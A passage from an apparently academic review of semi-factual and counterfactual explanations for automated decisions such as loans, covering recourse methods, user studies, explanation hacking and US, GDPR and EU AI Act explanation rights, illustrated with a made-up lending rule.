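The first result is plausible, and the stronger preference after a refusal makes sense, since a refused customer has more need of a reason. But the alternative in this study gave no reason. Without a third version that named a feature at random, we cannot tell whether participants valued the right reason or any reason. Participants were also asked which feedback was more useful, not what they had learned about the model. The sample is also small, since each percentage rests on 240 choices made by only 15 people.

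In the second study, neither statement mentioned a hidden feature. Aryal and Keane suggest that people may sense another factor even when nobody names it. A simpler possible explanation is that participants preferred the good semi-factuals because they also contained larger, more impressive changes to the key feature. That would support the old idea from case-based reasoning that bigger differences are more convincing, but it would not be evidence about hidden features.

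### Checking that a feature really is irrelevant

An auditor often wants to show that a model ignores a feature, such as skin colour. A semi-factual is weak evidence for this because a feature can have a large effect on the score without changing the decision, as in E's case. Comparing scores is much better if the auditor can see them. Changing E's age to 40 raises the score from −13 to 19, which reveals the penalty for age.

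In *Relevant Irrelevance*, Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2024) developed a type of explanation for this purpose called an alterfactual. It changes irrelevant features as much as possible while keeping both the decision and the distance from the decision boundary the same. A semi-factual, by contrast, moves towards the boundary. Changing B's age from 40 to 55 is a simple alterfactual, because B's score stays at 30.

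When several features change at once, an unchanged distance does not prove that those features are irrelevant. If A earned 10 more and owed 20 more, the score would still be 10, but only because two important changes cancelled out. Mertes and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot guarantee that relevant features stayed the same, though they found it a good indicator in practice. An auditor can avoid the problem with a loan application by changing one feature at a time, but this is harder with an image because a visible feature such as colour involves many pixels.

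They tested alterfactuals with 131 people and a network that distinguishes ankle boots from sneakers. People who saw alterfactuals, alone or with counterfactuals, were better at predicting the network's answers than people who saw only counterfactuals or no explanation. But they were no better at judging which features mattered to the network's answers, which is what alterfactuals are supposed to show. The researchers think the task may have been too familiar, since even people without explanations were good at identifying the relevant features.

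Semi-factuals are more useful to an auditor when the change *should* have mattered. Suppose an image model labels a photograph "cow", and an engineer paints out the cow and leaves the grass. If the label stays the same, this semi-factual reveals a spurious pattern, a link that holds in the training data but has nothing to do with the right answer. A lender that would approve someone "even if they had no income" has a similar problem. Aryal and Keane note that researchers have begun to use semi-factuals to find spurious patterns and bias. This evidence is easier to interpret than a claim of fairness because one such case is enough to show that something is wrong.

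### When the model declines to decide

Some models also calculate a certainty score for each case and give no prediction if the score is below a threshold. A lender might use such a model to pass doubtful applications to a member of staff. In *Even if* (2022), Artelt and Hammer measure certainty by how well the training data supports the most likely answer, and use semi-factuals to explain why the model gave no prediction.

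Suppose the threshold is 0.4 and the model's certainty about an applicant's case is 0.1. The program searches for a changed case with a certainty above 0.1 but still below 0.4. It favours changes that are large, involve few features and differ from the semi-factuals it has already found. If halving the applicant's debt raises the certainty only to 0.3, the lender can say, "Even if you owed half as much, the model's certainty would still have been too low for a decision."

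The model must be more certain about the changed application than about the original, so the program cannot offer a change that only makes the application more unusual. The applicant learns that the debt alone did not make the application too unusual for the model. The debt may still be part of the reason, because the model may remain too uncertain about an application with two unusual features when only one of them changes.

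## Semi-factuals used to show a person what they can afford to change

Most early work on semi-factuals used the usual setting for counterfactuals, in which a lender has refused someone a loan. Kenny and Huang's method instead starts from a favourable decision and looks for changes that would benefit the person while still letting them get the loan. In their examples, an approved borrower could halve the down payment, or work eight hours less a week and take twice as long to repay.

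Applicant B, who could borrow three times as much and still get approval, has 10 points to spare and could use them in any of these ways:

| What B might want to do | B's value now | Furthest value at which the lender still approves |
|---|---|---|
| Borrow more | 40 | 140 |
| Take on other debt | 40 | 60 |
| Earn less | 54 | 44 |
| Apply later in life | Age 40 | Age 60 |

### Gain and cost

If x is the person's current data and x′ is their data after the action a has taken effect, the gain is:

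> G(x, a) = the payoff from the difference between x and x′

Recourse methods look for the action with the lowest cost, whereas Kenny and Huang look for the one with the highest gain. Their gain also includes an action's effects on other features, while cost usually covers only what the person changes directly. Suppose B would like to work four days a week instead of five, which would cut B's income by a fifth, from 54 to 43.2. The gain includes the free day and the lost pay. B's score would fall to 19.2, so the lender would refuse, and a program that ignored the effect on income would miss this. B could safely take half a day off each week, which would leave an income of 48.6 and a score of 24.6.

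Gain can also be negative. Someone who wants more time with their family gains by working less and loses by working more. Earlier methods measured only distance, so they would count both changes as equally good. The drawback of measuring gain is that somebody has to decide what counts as a benefit for each person.

One way to do this is to ask people to rank the changes they would like. *Even-if Explanations* (Alfano, Greco and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a company that rejects job applicants only if they want both part-time work and a salary of at least $5,000 a month. One applicant has asked for a full-time job on site at a lower salary. The company would still hire this person for remote work at a higher salary, or for part-time remote work. Both options change two features, so a program that only counts changes can't choose between them. If the applicant cares more about pay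 than hours, a program that uses this ranking picks the higher salary.

### What the program maximises

Kenny and Huang's method, S-GEN, searches for several suggestions at once. Leaving out some details, the search is:

> Find actions a₁, …, aₘ that maximise the average of P(x, aᵢ) × G(x, aᵢ), plus γ × R, subject to approval of every case close to each result

P is the plausibility of the change. Multiplying the gain by P prevents the program from choosing a large but unrealistic benefit. Suppose borrowing 140 has a gain of 100 and a plausibility of 0.1, while borrowing 90 has a gain of 50 and a plausibility of 0.6. The products are 10 and 30, so the program chooses the smaller loan. If it added the two numbers instead, the sums would be 100.1 and 50.6, and it would choose the larger loan.

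R is the diversity of the suggestions, measured as the average distance between pairs of results, and γ sets its weight. Diversity gives people a choice, but combining suggestions from a varied list carries a risk that combining recourse actions usually doesn't. Under the made-up rule, a refused applicant who follows two pieces of good advice does more than necessary, whereas B could lose the loan by making two changes. B would be approved with a loan of 120 or an income of 46, but with both B would score only 46 − 20 − 12 = 14. Similarly, the company would reject the job applicant's request for both part-time work and a higher salary. A lender that gives B a list should therefore add that B can choose only one item from it.

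The last part of the formula, robustness, requires the model to approve the suggested result and every case within a set distance of it.

If a structural causal model is available and the prediction model's output changes smoothly, S-GEN improves each action in small steps. It first gives heavy weight to keeping the approval, then gradually shifts the weight towards gain. It stops at the last step before the model rejects the result or any of a sample of nearby cases. Kenny and Huang treat plausibility as guaranteed in this version because the causal model adjusts the other features.

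When there is no causal model, S-GEN uses a genetic algorithm, which starts with random candidates, keeps the best, and combines and alters them over 20 generations. It needs only the model's yes-or-no decisions. Gain is the distance from the original case, within the directions that the researchers allow, and plausibility depends on the distance to the nearest real case. Robustness is now part of the score instead of a strict requirement. It is measured as the share of randomly altered versions of the result that the model still approves, so in principle a large gain can offset low robustness.

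### Why the margin matters more than in recourse

A refused applicant who follows wrong advice wastes some effort but is otherwise no worse off, while an approved borrower can lose something they already had. Kenny and Huang describe a borrower who learns that they could triple their loan and then spends six months looking for a bigger house. If the borrower gets another credit card in the meantime, they may no longer qualify.

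With a loan of 140, B would score exactly 20, and any new debt would lead to a refusal. If the lender wants its advice to hold even if B's debt grows by 10, it has to keep 5 points in reserve, which lowers the limit from 140 to 90. The reserve would also protect B against a small change in the lender's rule, but not a large one.

How much B could lose depends on the lender's terms and on the action. If the original offer remains open, B can ask for 140, be refused, and still take the 40. But Kenny and Huang's tests allow changes that are hard to undo, such as spending savings, selling property and leaving a job to start a business. A lender could remove much of the risk by committing in writing to a higher limit for six months. Kenny and Huang think robustness may not be necessary for advice that a person can follow immediately.

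The larger loan isn't necessarily a good idea, even if approval is guaranteed. If the lender's model is accurate, every point B gives up makes B less likely to repay. The gain function accounts for this risk only if someone adds it.

### Tests against adapted methods

Kenny and Huang first tested S-GEN without a causal model, on two loan datasets and one about breast cancer. They compared it with DiCE, PIECE and the method for explaining why a model declined to decide, all adapted to the task. DiCE, for example, found a counterfactual and then a counterfactual to that, which was back on the favourable side of the boundary. Averaged over the datasets, S-GEN scored best on gain, plausibility, robustness and diversity. Results for individual datasets were more mixed, with S-GEN significantly better than both DiCE and PIECE on 11 of 16 tests and significantly worse than one of them only on the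 plausibility test for German credit data.

The result for gain is not surprising, since a method designed to go far should beat one designed to stay close. In Aryal and Keane's comparison, though, four other methods went further on the German credit data than the method designed to go far.

The second set of tests used causal models for census data and for the COMPAS data on reoffending. Kenny and Huang compared their method with two recourse methods, stopping each one just before it crossed the decision boundary.

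| Method | Robust suggestions | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| S-GEN | 87% | 0.84 |
| Recourse method designed for robustness | 54% | 0.34 |
| Ordinary causal recourse | 7.2% | 0.43 |

Kenny and Huang counted a suggestion as robust if an adversarial attack could not find a refusal within a small distance of it. The 7.2% shows how unsafe it is to take a method made for refused applicants and stop it early. S-GEN's failure rate of 13% is still high for people who could lose a loan. S-GEN probably failed because it checks a random sample of nearby cases, while the attack looks for the worst one.

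On the census data, S-GEN's average gain rose from 0.055 to 0.063 when the researchers included each action's effects on other features. They take this as evidence that causal effects matter when calculating a person's gain.

These figures measure benefit only if people want the permitted changes, and Kenny and Huang permitted some strange ones. In the COMPAS tests, more prior offences counted as a gain. In one loan dataset, people could move towards more bankruptcies, on the grounds that someone might declare bankruptcy to keep some assets. In the breast cancer data, they could move towards a less healthy weight. The researchers acknowledge that real users would have to set their own limits. The tests therefore show that S-GEN can find large changes that keep a favourable decision, but not that people would benefit from them.

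### Which statements people rated as useful

Kenny and Huang also asked 15 people in the United States to read descriptions of six loan applications, three accepted and three refused. For each application, participants saw a semi-factual from S-GEN and a counterfactual from DiCE, and rated how useful each explanation was from 1 to 5.

| Decision | Semi-factual | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 3.60 | 2.33 |
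| Refused | 2.60 | 4.53 |

Both differences were statistically significant even with only 15 people, because each person rated both kinds of statement and the differences were large. But 15 people are too few to show how preferences vary between groups, and three accepted loans are too few to show whether the result holds for other cases. In 2026, Aryal and Keane still knew of no other study in explainable AI that had compared people's preferences for the two forms.

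The wording makes the result harder to interpret. Kate, an accepted applicant, asked for $932 over six months. According to the semi-factual, the bank will still accept her if she wants to raise the amount to $2,841 and have four or five credit cards. According to the counterfactual, the bank would have rejected her if the loan had lasted 44 months and her savings had been under $100. The semi-factual sounds like an offer, while the counterfactual describes a misfortune she avoided. For the refused applicants, the counterfactual describes how to get the loan and the semi-factual describes another refusal. In both halves of the study, people preferred the kind of statement that ended in an acceptance.

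They may therefore have been rating the prospect of a loan rather than the form of the explanation. The two forms can contain almost the same information. For example, "Even if you asked for 140, we would approve you" and "if you asked for more than 140, we would refuse you" give B the same limit. A fairer test would have used both forms to state the largest loan Kate could get.

The ratings also came from people who were not applying for a loan. Kenny and Huang accept that they showed only that people perceive semi-factuals as more useful after a favourable decision. A borrower might give a high rating to the news that they could get a bigger loan, then take it and regret it.

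### Telling refused applicants what would not help

The low rating for semi-factuals about refusals fits Kenny and Huang's view that such statements are uninformative and make people's situation seem hopeless. Yet Aryal and Keane's survey uses one as a standard example, in which a bank tells a customer that it would have refused the loan even if their income had been twice as high.

Suppose applicant F is 75, earns 30, owes 10 and asks for 10. F's score is 30 − 5 − 1 − 40 = −16. If F earned twice as much, the score would be 14, and the lender would still refuse.

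The statement could be very useful to F. Someone planning to take a second job to qualify would learn that it wouldn't get them this loan from this lender. Recourse advice describes what would work, and if nothing would, a person may keep trying unless someone tells them that.

But a 40-year-old with F's finances would score 24 and get the loan, so F was refused because of age. After hearing that even twice the income would have failed, F may conclude that F's finances ruled out a loan and never ask about other reasons. If the rules forbid the lender to hold age against applicants, F may therefore fail to make a justified complaint.

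Both readings are reasonable, and the statement is true in both. Aryal and Keane's requirements for a fair semi-factual wouldn't settle the matter. Among other things, the changed feature should not be a stand-in for another, the change should be robust, and the result should not depend on subtle interactions with other features. The statement about F's income meets all three requirements. To be fair to F, the lender would have to add a counterfactual, that it would have approved a 40-year-old with the same income.

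Aryal and Keane cite Green (2008) when they warn about this kind of dissuasion. In one of Green's experiments, people decided how much money to give to research on genetically modified crops. If they had thought of an argument against it, arguments in favour no longer affected their decision. By analogy, one good reason for F not to complain might outweigh several reasons to complain. But this evidence is indirect, because deciding how much to give to research is very different from deciding whether to challenge a refusal.

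The evidence for helplessness is weaker. Kenny and Huang cite the experiment about the Olympic runner, in which McCloy and Byrne measured regret, self-blame and how bad people felt, but not helplessness. Students who completed an "even if" thought felt slightly less bad (6.68 out of 9 on average) than those who did neither task (7.30). That supports Kenny and Keane's suggestion that semi-factuals could soften bad news. However, reading that the other drug had the same side effects, which is more like hearing a lender's explanation, reduced only the students' regret. They felt about as bad (7.07) as those who read nothing about the other drug (7.16).

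The runner also could not change the result, whereas F can apply elsewhere or complain. Less regret is good for someone who could have done nothing differently. But if it also makes people less likely to challenge an unfair decision, it benefits the lender more than it benefits them. None of these experiments tested whether it has this effect.

### Who gains from the advice

Kenny and Huang argue that starting from a favourable decision removes the danger of persuading people to accept a bad one. They add that banks have little reason to volunteer this information, because a larger down payment lowers the bank's risk. Requiring banks to provide it could therefore make lending fairer.

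This is convincing for down payments but less so for the size of the loan. A lender earns interest on what it lends, so it may be willing to tell B about a loan of 120. It has much less reason to tell B that a smaller down payment would be enough. If lenders choose which semi-factuals to give, borrowers will probably hear more about the ones that make money for the lender. B could ask for the limit on each feature separately, which would give the lender less choice over what to disclose.

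Some information would have to come from someone other than the lender. In an example from Aryal and Keane, a borrower with a loan at 5% interest learns that another bank would have charged 2%. The first bank's model has no information about the other bank's rate, and the first bank would probably not want to advertise it.

Lenders also have a legitimate reason to be careful, because this advice can make many safe borrowers likely to default. Recourse that stops at the decision boundary can also leave a lender with many borrowers who are likely to default, but they weren't safe borrowers to begin with. A lender that expected this advice to make borrowers riskier might raise its threshold for everyone.

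Kenny and Huang also suggest telling a patient that they would remain at low risk of a disease even if they halved their dose of a drug. They point out that doctors often prescribe too much and that drug companies have no incentive to tell patients so. A lower dose could spare the patient side effects, but this advice needs much stronger evidence than the advice to B. B wants the lender's approval, and the lender can check whether B would get it by running the model. The patient wants to stay healthy, which a model's prediction can't guarantee. If the patients on low doses in the training data were healthier to begin with, the model may predict a low risk for someone who actually needs the full dose.

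The same applies to Aryal and Keane's example of a farmer who hears that half the fertiliser would produce the same high yield. The farmer would save money, but a fertiliser company would lose a sale and so is unlikely to offer this advice. If the model is wrong, the farmer loses part of the harvest. Unlike the patient, though, the farmer can try the advice on one field first.

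## Reasons or advice: what a person is owed and what the law asks for

The made-up lender could send A one of two truthful letters, one listing what counted against A, including 20 points for age, and the other advising A to reduce their debt by 20. Researchers disagree about which letter a lender should send to someone it has refused, and lawmakers in the United States and the European Union have given their own answers.

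### Why advice may not be an explanation

Sullivan and Verreault-Julien (2022), in *From Explanation to Recommendation*, argue that recourse is a recommendation, not an explanation. An explanation fills a gap in what someone knows, while recourse picks, from a very large number of possible actions, a few that suit one person, much as a shopping site picks products. Karimi and colleagues had already separated contrastive explanations from consequential recommendations because recommendations need causal knowledge. Sullivan and Verreault-Julien instead separate the two by their goals, and argue that a lender can succeed at either while failing at the other.

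A lender can easily explain a decision without offering recourse, as the statement about A being five years younger does. The lender could explain its refusal even if nothing the applicant did could lead to a loan.

Advice that doesn't explain is harder to find. Sullivan and Verreault-Julien have in mind a decision that depended mainly on something the person cannot change, so that advice about debt leaves out the main reason. In A's case, debt and age each took 20 points off the score, so the debt advice gives only one of two equally important reasons. Applicant G, a clearer case, is 75, earns 65, owes 10 and asks for 10, and so scores 65 − 5 − 1 − 40 = 19. If G owed 2 less, the lender would approve the loan. This is good advice, but G might conclude from it that a small debt was the main reason for the refusal, when debt took off 5 points and age took off 40.

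G may still have learned something. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh accept that on the least demanding philosophical accounts, any answer to a what-if question gives a little understanding, but they think real understanding requires grasping the core of what an outcome depends on. The moon's gravity is part of the full explanation of why a ripe apple falls, but someone who knew only about the moon would not understand why apples fall. G's debt is peripheral in the same way. The claim that recourse is never an explanation still seems too strong, because A's debt is central to A's outcome. The weaker claim, that explaining the decision is not what makes a counterfactual good advice, holds for both applicants.

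The new label changes how counterfactuals should be tested. Mothilal and colleagues tested their sets of counterfactuals by how much they conveyed about the decision boundary, which is the wrong test if the aim is to advise. Sullivan and Verreault-Julien also want researchers to settle what to recommend before they decide how to word it for the person, since the best wording may not be a counterfactual.

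Their ethical standard is the economist Amartya Sen's capability approach, which judges people's situations by what they are really free to do and be, not just by what is formally possible. A is allowed to pay off 20, but has the capability to do so only with enough money. Two people with equal savings may also differ in what they can do with them. On this view, good advice may direct a person to a point far from the decision boundary, if they can actually reach it.

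### The case for putting recourse first

Sullivan and Kasirzadeh call the view that feasible, actionable counterfactuals are ethically preferable to other explanations "recourse-first". Venkatasubramanian and Alfano gave its main defence in 2020, arguing that recourse is what the philosopher Philip Pettit calls a robust good. Honesty is a robust good because an honest person tells the truth on many occasions. As Sullivan and Verreault-Julien summarise the argument, someone with recourse can likewise expect to obtain decisions in a range of circumstances, without depending on luck or other people's discretion.

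This matters because a person's other plans often depend on the decision. Someone may want a loan to buy a car, need the car to take a well-paid job, and want the job to care for a family. Refusing the loan upsets the whole plan. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano call the ability to pursue long-term plans "temporally extended agency", and they value recourse both for its benefits and as a matter of human dignity. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh add that a program can tailor recourse to what a person is willing to do, which may increase people's trust in the system and their sense of control.

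This is a good argument for having recourse, but most recourse advice provides much less than the argument describes. The debt advice gives A one way to get one loan from one lender, and it works only while the lender keeps its present rule. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano discuss changes to the model as a problem that researchers must solve before recourse can provide the benefits they describe.

A person also needs reasons in order to plan. Suppose A can pay off 4 a year. After reading the second letter, A would expect to qualify in five years. But each year, A's score gains 2 points from the smaller debt and loses 2 for age. At 70, with a debt of 20, A would score 54 − 10 − 4 − 30 = 10, the same as today. A defender of recourse could correctly answer that good advice would raise the target by 4 for each year A needs. But unless A were told about the age penalty, A could hardly make sense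 of a target that keeps moving.

### The case for putting understanding first

Sullivan and Kasirzadeh argue instead that explanations aimed at understanding are ethically preferable to recourse. They point out that such explanations also help people plan by showing them which possibilities are closed.

One of their objections is that recourse shifts responsibility. They imagine a fire that spreads quickly through a block of flats because the developer broke safety regulations by using flammable materials. The useful counterfactual is that the fire would not have spread if the developer had followed the regulations. A landlord inspired by research on recourse would instead tell the tenants that the fire would not have spread if they had kept furniture and books away from the walls and installed several fountains. That might be true, and the tenants could do it in their next home, but it blames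 the wrong people. Similarly, telling A to owe less makes the refusal A's problem to fix, while the statement about age directs attention to the bank's choices.

The comparison works only if the bank has done something wrong. If a lender refuses a 40-year-old who owes far more than they can repay, advice to owe less rightly treats the applicant as responsible, and Sullivan and Kasirzadeh accept that there are such cases. They object that offering recourse assumes the model is fair, which is unwise when so many models have turned out to be biased. Even a fair model may reflect injustice elsewhere. Their example is COMPAS, which scores people who have been arrested on their risk of being arrested again. Its scores probably depend partly on how the police patrol different neighbourhoods, and advice about what an individual could change would not reveal that.

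Critics also object to what recourse assumes about people's lives. A suggestion such as "If you had a career in engineering instead of teaching" ignores discrimination, a crowded job market and the cost of retraining. Advice to cut non-essential spending depends on a judgement about what is essential, and some people would count family gatherings or donations to their church as essential. The objection about careers is to bad advice, and methods that let people rule out changes partly address it. The objection about values is harder to answer, because ranking actions by difficulty requires assumptions about what a person can easily do without.

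Their most original objection concerns explanation hacking, or picking whichever counterfactual suits the organisation. The name comes from p-hacking, in which researchers keep collecting data or switching variables until a result reaches statistical significance. Suppose the made-up lender's policy is to report the smallest reduction in debt that would have changed the decision, whenever one exists. Every letter would be true and helpful, but an auditor could read a thousand of them without finding any mention of age. The lender could even defend the policy as good recourse, since nobody can change their age.

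Sullivan and Kasirzadeh recommend that researchers register their assumptions and methods in advance, as scientists do to prevent p-hacking, and keep to them. A person might then receive a counterfactual that conflicts with their values, but they would have real grounds to trust or distrust the system.

Understanding-first explanations are also open to hacking, as Sullivan and Kasirzadeh admit. They want explanations to give the core reasons for a decision, but they offer no method for finding them and suspect that counterfactuals may be the wrong tool. Even under the made-up lender's simple rule, the factor that counted most against A depends on whom A is compared with, so a lender could choose the core reason by choosing the comparison.

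### Giving a person both

One response to this dispute is to send A both letters. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh agree that a lender may add recourse if it is labelled a recommendation, but they say the lender should always include an explanation aimed at understanding. Sometimes one counterfactual serves both purposes. If a 40-year-old is refused only because of debt, a counterfactual with less debt both explains the refusal and shows what to change.

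A lender could give A both the reasons and the advice in a few lines: "Your age and your debt each took 20 points off your score, which was 10 points too low. We would approve this loan today if you owed 20 less. Each year you wait adds 4 to that amount." The first sentence makes the other two more useful.

So the two views differ more over what a lender must say than over what it may say. A person given only reasons, like A, can work out some of the advice or ask for it, but if the lender gives only advice, A can't know there is anything else to ask about. That favours requiring lenders to give reasons, but it assumes that A can understand them and that a lender can identify them without hacking.

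### Principal reasons and counterfactuals

*The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) compares the two kinds of letter as they exist in practice. One gives principal reasons, which come from US credit law, and the other gives counterfactuals, which come from computer science. The paper calls both "feature-highlighting explanations" because they single out a few features and leave out the rest.

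Barocas and colleagues trace the difference between principal reasons and counterfactuals to two ideas of what it means to respect someone's autonomy. Principal reasons belong to procedural justice, in which people deserve to know what counted against them whether or not they can use the information. Counterfactuals are based on autonomy as the ability to act, which requires people to know how their choices affect the outcome. A lender giving principal reasons looks for serious deficiencies, while one giving counterfactuals looks for criteria the applicant narrowly missed. Features that are hard or impossible to change may therefore belong in the reasons but not in the advice. Barocas and colleagues worry that counterfactuals could mislead people into thinking that the decision depended on things under their control.

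Counterfactuals need more assumptions to be useful. Some of these are familiar from the work on recourse, for example that one feature can change while the others stay the same. Barocas and colleagues add several others:

- The person has no other goals that the advice would harm. Someone who wants a new job for its better health insurance will not stay put because a lender's model rewards long employment.
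- The decision has only two outcomes. In reality, a lender also sets an interest rate. A borrower who wants only a cheap loan learns little from hearing how to qualify for an expensive one, and may not realise that a cheaper one exists.
- More of a good thing is always better. A model might favour people who have spent two to four years in their job over those who have spent five or more. Someone who overshoots the target could then end up worse off.

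Principal reasons depend on the last of these too. A letter that gives "length of employment" as a reason doesn't show whether the time was too short or too long. Both kinds of letter also depend on how the lender scales features measured in different units, which is also a problem for distance measures.

A lender can work out the reasons for its decision about A from the application form, but to advise A well, it would need to know about A's health, family and plans. Barocas and colleagues call this an autonomy paradox, because the lender would have to invade people's privacy to respect their choices. People give such information to their lawyers, but lawyers must act in their clients' interests and lenders need not. A lender that chooses which interest rate to explain could choose the one that earns it the most. Barocas and colleagues therefore suggest exploring a fiduciary duty, a legal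 obligation to give explanations that serve the applicant's best interests. At a minimum, they want lenders to disclose how they generate their explanations.

A lender could avoid the paradox by letting applicants try out changes for themselves, and some companies already offer credit-score simulators. Applicants could then use what they know about their own lives without telling the lender. But someone could reconstruct the model with enough attempts, so Barocas and colleagues doubt that companies will allow much exploration. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh object to such tools because browsing counterfactuals invites people to pick the explanation they like, though they concede that browsing may still help someone find advice. A lender could respect both concerns by fixing in advance how it identifies reasons and letting people explore only what they might do next.

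### United States: the actual reasons

None of the laws discussed here requires a lender to tell a refused applicant what to change. US credit law comes closest in its stated purpose, but its detailed rules are about the reasons for a refusal.

Barocas and colleagues describe the credit rules in force when they wrote. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender that refuses someone credit to send an adverse action notice with specific reasons. The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires a similar list of at most four key factors, a limit lenders also observe in practice under Regulation B. The regulation's sample form includes reasons such as "length of employment" and "no credit file". A lender must give the actual reasons and may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason.

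When Congress considered the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in the 1970s, one of its aims was to educate consumers. Refused applicants would learn, for example, that they had moved or changed jobs too recently, or had already borrowed too much. Some scholars have inferred from this that counterfactuals would serve the law's purpose. But under the official interpretation of Regulation B, the lender's notice need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the residence was too short.

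The official interpretation suggests two ways to find the principal reasons. A lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who scored at or just above the minimum, or with the average among all applicants. It then reports the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below. Neither method looks for the change that would reverse the decision. With some invented averages, they work like this for A:

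| Factor | A's points | Average, people who just passed | A's difference | Average, all applicants | A's difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 54 | 46 | +8 | 72 | −18 |
| Debt | −20 | −16 | −4 | −10 | −10 |
| Loan | −4 | −5 | +1 | −5 | +1 |
| Age | −20 | −4 | −16 | −6 | −14 |

Three reasonable methods each put a different factor first in explaining A's result. When A is compared with people who just passed, the main reason is age, followed by debt. When A is compared with all applicants, it is income, followed by age and debt, even though A earns more than the average person who just passed. The closest counterfactual, with each change divided by that feature's median absolute deviation, changes debt.

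The law leaves this choice to lenders, and Barocas and colleagues are not sure that lenders use either of the suggested methods. But both methods put age on A's list, which matters because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act is meant to prevent discrimination. A notice that listed only what A could change would leave out age and defeat that purpose.

### The GDPR: reasons for contesting a decision

The GDPR gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. Legal scholars argued for years over whether this amounted to a right to an explanation. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi rejected that reading in the title of a 2017 article.

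The Court of Justice of the European Union settled the matter in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract on the basis of an automated assessment by the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. When CK asked for an explanation, the scoring company told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight and supplied a score suggesting that her credit was very good, which could not explain why she had been refused.

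The Court held that people have a genuine right to an explanation of how the automated process worked and of its result in their own case. The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, concisely and intelligibly, so that the person can understand which of their personal data it used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough, and the company must explain the system even if it is complex.

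According to the judgment, when a decision is fully automated, the right to this information mainly exists to let people express their view of the decision and contest it, which they can't do properly without understanding the reasons for it. The Court never mentioned helping people to qualify next time. It did note that the word for "meaningful" is closer to "useful" in the Dutch and Portuguese versions of the GDPR, which someone who favours recourse might cite, but it treated the different versions as complementary.

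The Court of Justice said the Austrian court could find it sufficient to tell CK to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result. That is very like a counterfactual, and it supports what Wachter and colleagues had proposed for the GDPR eight years earlier. But it is only one acceptable way to explain such a decision, and the wording does not limit it to changes a person can make. A court-appointed expert listed date of birth, address and sex among the data behind CK's score. A counterfactual about her age or sex would be useless as advice, though it might give her grounds for a complaint.

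The wording may cover semi-factuals too. A statement that A would have been refused even if A had asked for a quarter of the loan also shows A how far a change in the data would have affected the result. By itself, though, it would not give A the reasons for the refusal.

The Court pointed out that a separate part of the same article entitles people to see their personal data and check its accuracy. A can therefore discover directly, without a counterfactual, that the lender has recorded a debt of 40 as 400. This supports Huang and Grote's doubts about using counterfactuals to find errors.

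Companies can't avoid explaining a decision just by claiming that their model is a trade secret. They must give the supervisory authority or a court the information they want to protect, and the authority or court then decides how much the person may see. This partly addresses Barocas and colleagues' worry about exposing the model, since a judge can check whether an explanation is accurate without publishing the formula.

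### The AI Act: an uncertain start

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act creates another right to an explanation. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on output from certain high-risk AI systems, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The systems covered are those listed in Annex III, except for one category, and the National Law Review includes credit assessment among them. According to the text in Prighter's *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)*, the organisation must clearly explain the system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken".

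Unlike the GDPR provision, Article 86 doesn't require the decision to be fully automated. If a bank employee refused A after looking at the model's score, A could still ask what part the score had played. But the article contains nothing about how to get a better result. Its supporters also present it as a way to challenge decisions, as in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) by BEUC, the European consumer organisation that campaigned for the right. According to an Austrian government guide for companies, the Sozialministerium's *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual* (2025), people often need an explanation before they can claim compensation or go to court.

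The right's starting date is less clear. The ministry's consumer guide, the *Enlightenment 4.0 Consumer manual* (2025), gave it as 2 August 2026. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act. It moved the main rules on Annex III systems to 2 December 2027 but kept 2 August 2026 as the general starting date, as FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) also shows. The postponed rules are in Chapter III of the Act, while Article 86 is in Chapter IX, according to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 86* page. The right therefore appears to have applied since August 2026.

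One reason for doubt is that Article 86 applies to "high-risk" systems, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk are among those postponed. One could answer that Article 86 needs only the list in Annex III, which already exists. The other reason is a transitional rule in the amending regulation. For high-risk systems already on the market when Chapter III starts to apply, the Act binds operators only if the design changes significantly from then on. "Operators" includes organisations that use a system as well as those that supply it. Read literally, this could mean that a bank with an existing model owes A no explanation under Article 86 until after December 2027, and then only if the model's design changes significantly.

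According to the regulation's preamble, the transitional rule is meant to let suppliers keep selling an existing system without new certification. This suggests that its drafters were thinking about product requirements, not about people who want reasons for a refusal, but the rule makes no exception for Article 86. A would have a stronger claim under the GDPR, provided that the decision was fully automated.

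### Whether advice alone would be enough

Suppose the lender sends A only the second letter, which says to owe 20 less. The lender would probably be breaking the US rules that Barocas and colleagues describe, because both of the officially suggested methods make age a principal reason. The letter would probably also fall short under the GDPR, since A could not tell from it that the lender had used A's age. And if Article 86 applies, age would very likely count as one of the main elements of the decision, because it lost A 20 points.

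The first letter could satisfy the same rules without giving advice if the lender wrote it clearly enough. An explanation hacker would therefore have to manipulate the choice of reasons, where the US rules leave lenders the most freedom.

These rules also give A little protection after A follows the advice. Wachter and colleagues proposed that the law treat a counterfactual as a promise, so that a lender would have to approve anyone who made the recommended changes, even if it had since updated its model. The duties described here only require the lender to explain a decision it has already made. If A pays off 20 but the lender has since changed its rule and refuses again, A is entitled to an explanation of the new refusal, but not to the loan.

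## What people do with explanations in experiments

The dispute over A's two letters depends partly on what people do with such letters. Supporters of giving reasons expect A to understand the decision better, and supporters of giving advice expect A to get a better decision next time. Experiments can test both expectations, but researchers have measured three things: whether people like an explanation, whether they predict the model better after seeing it, and whether they act better. The studies of semi-factuals described earlier, in which 15 people at a time rated statements or chose between them, measured only what people liked.

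### Predicting the model's decisions

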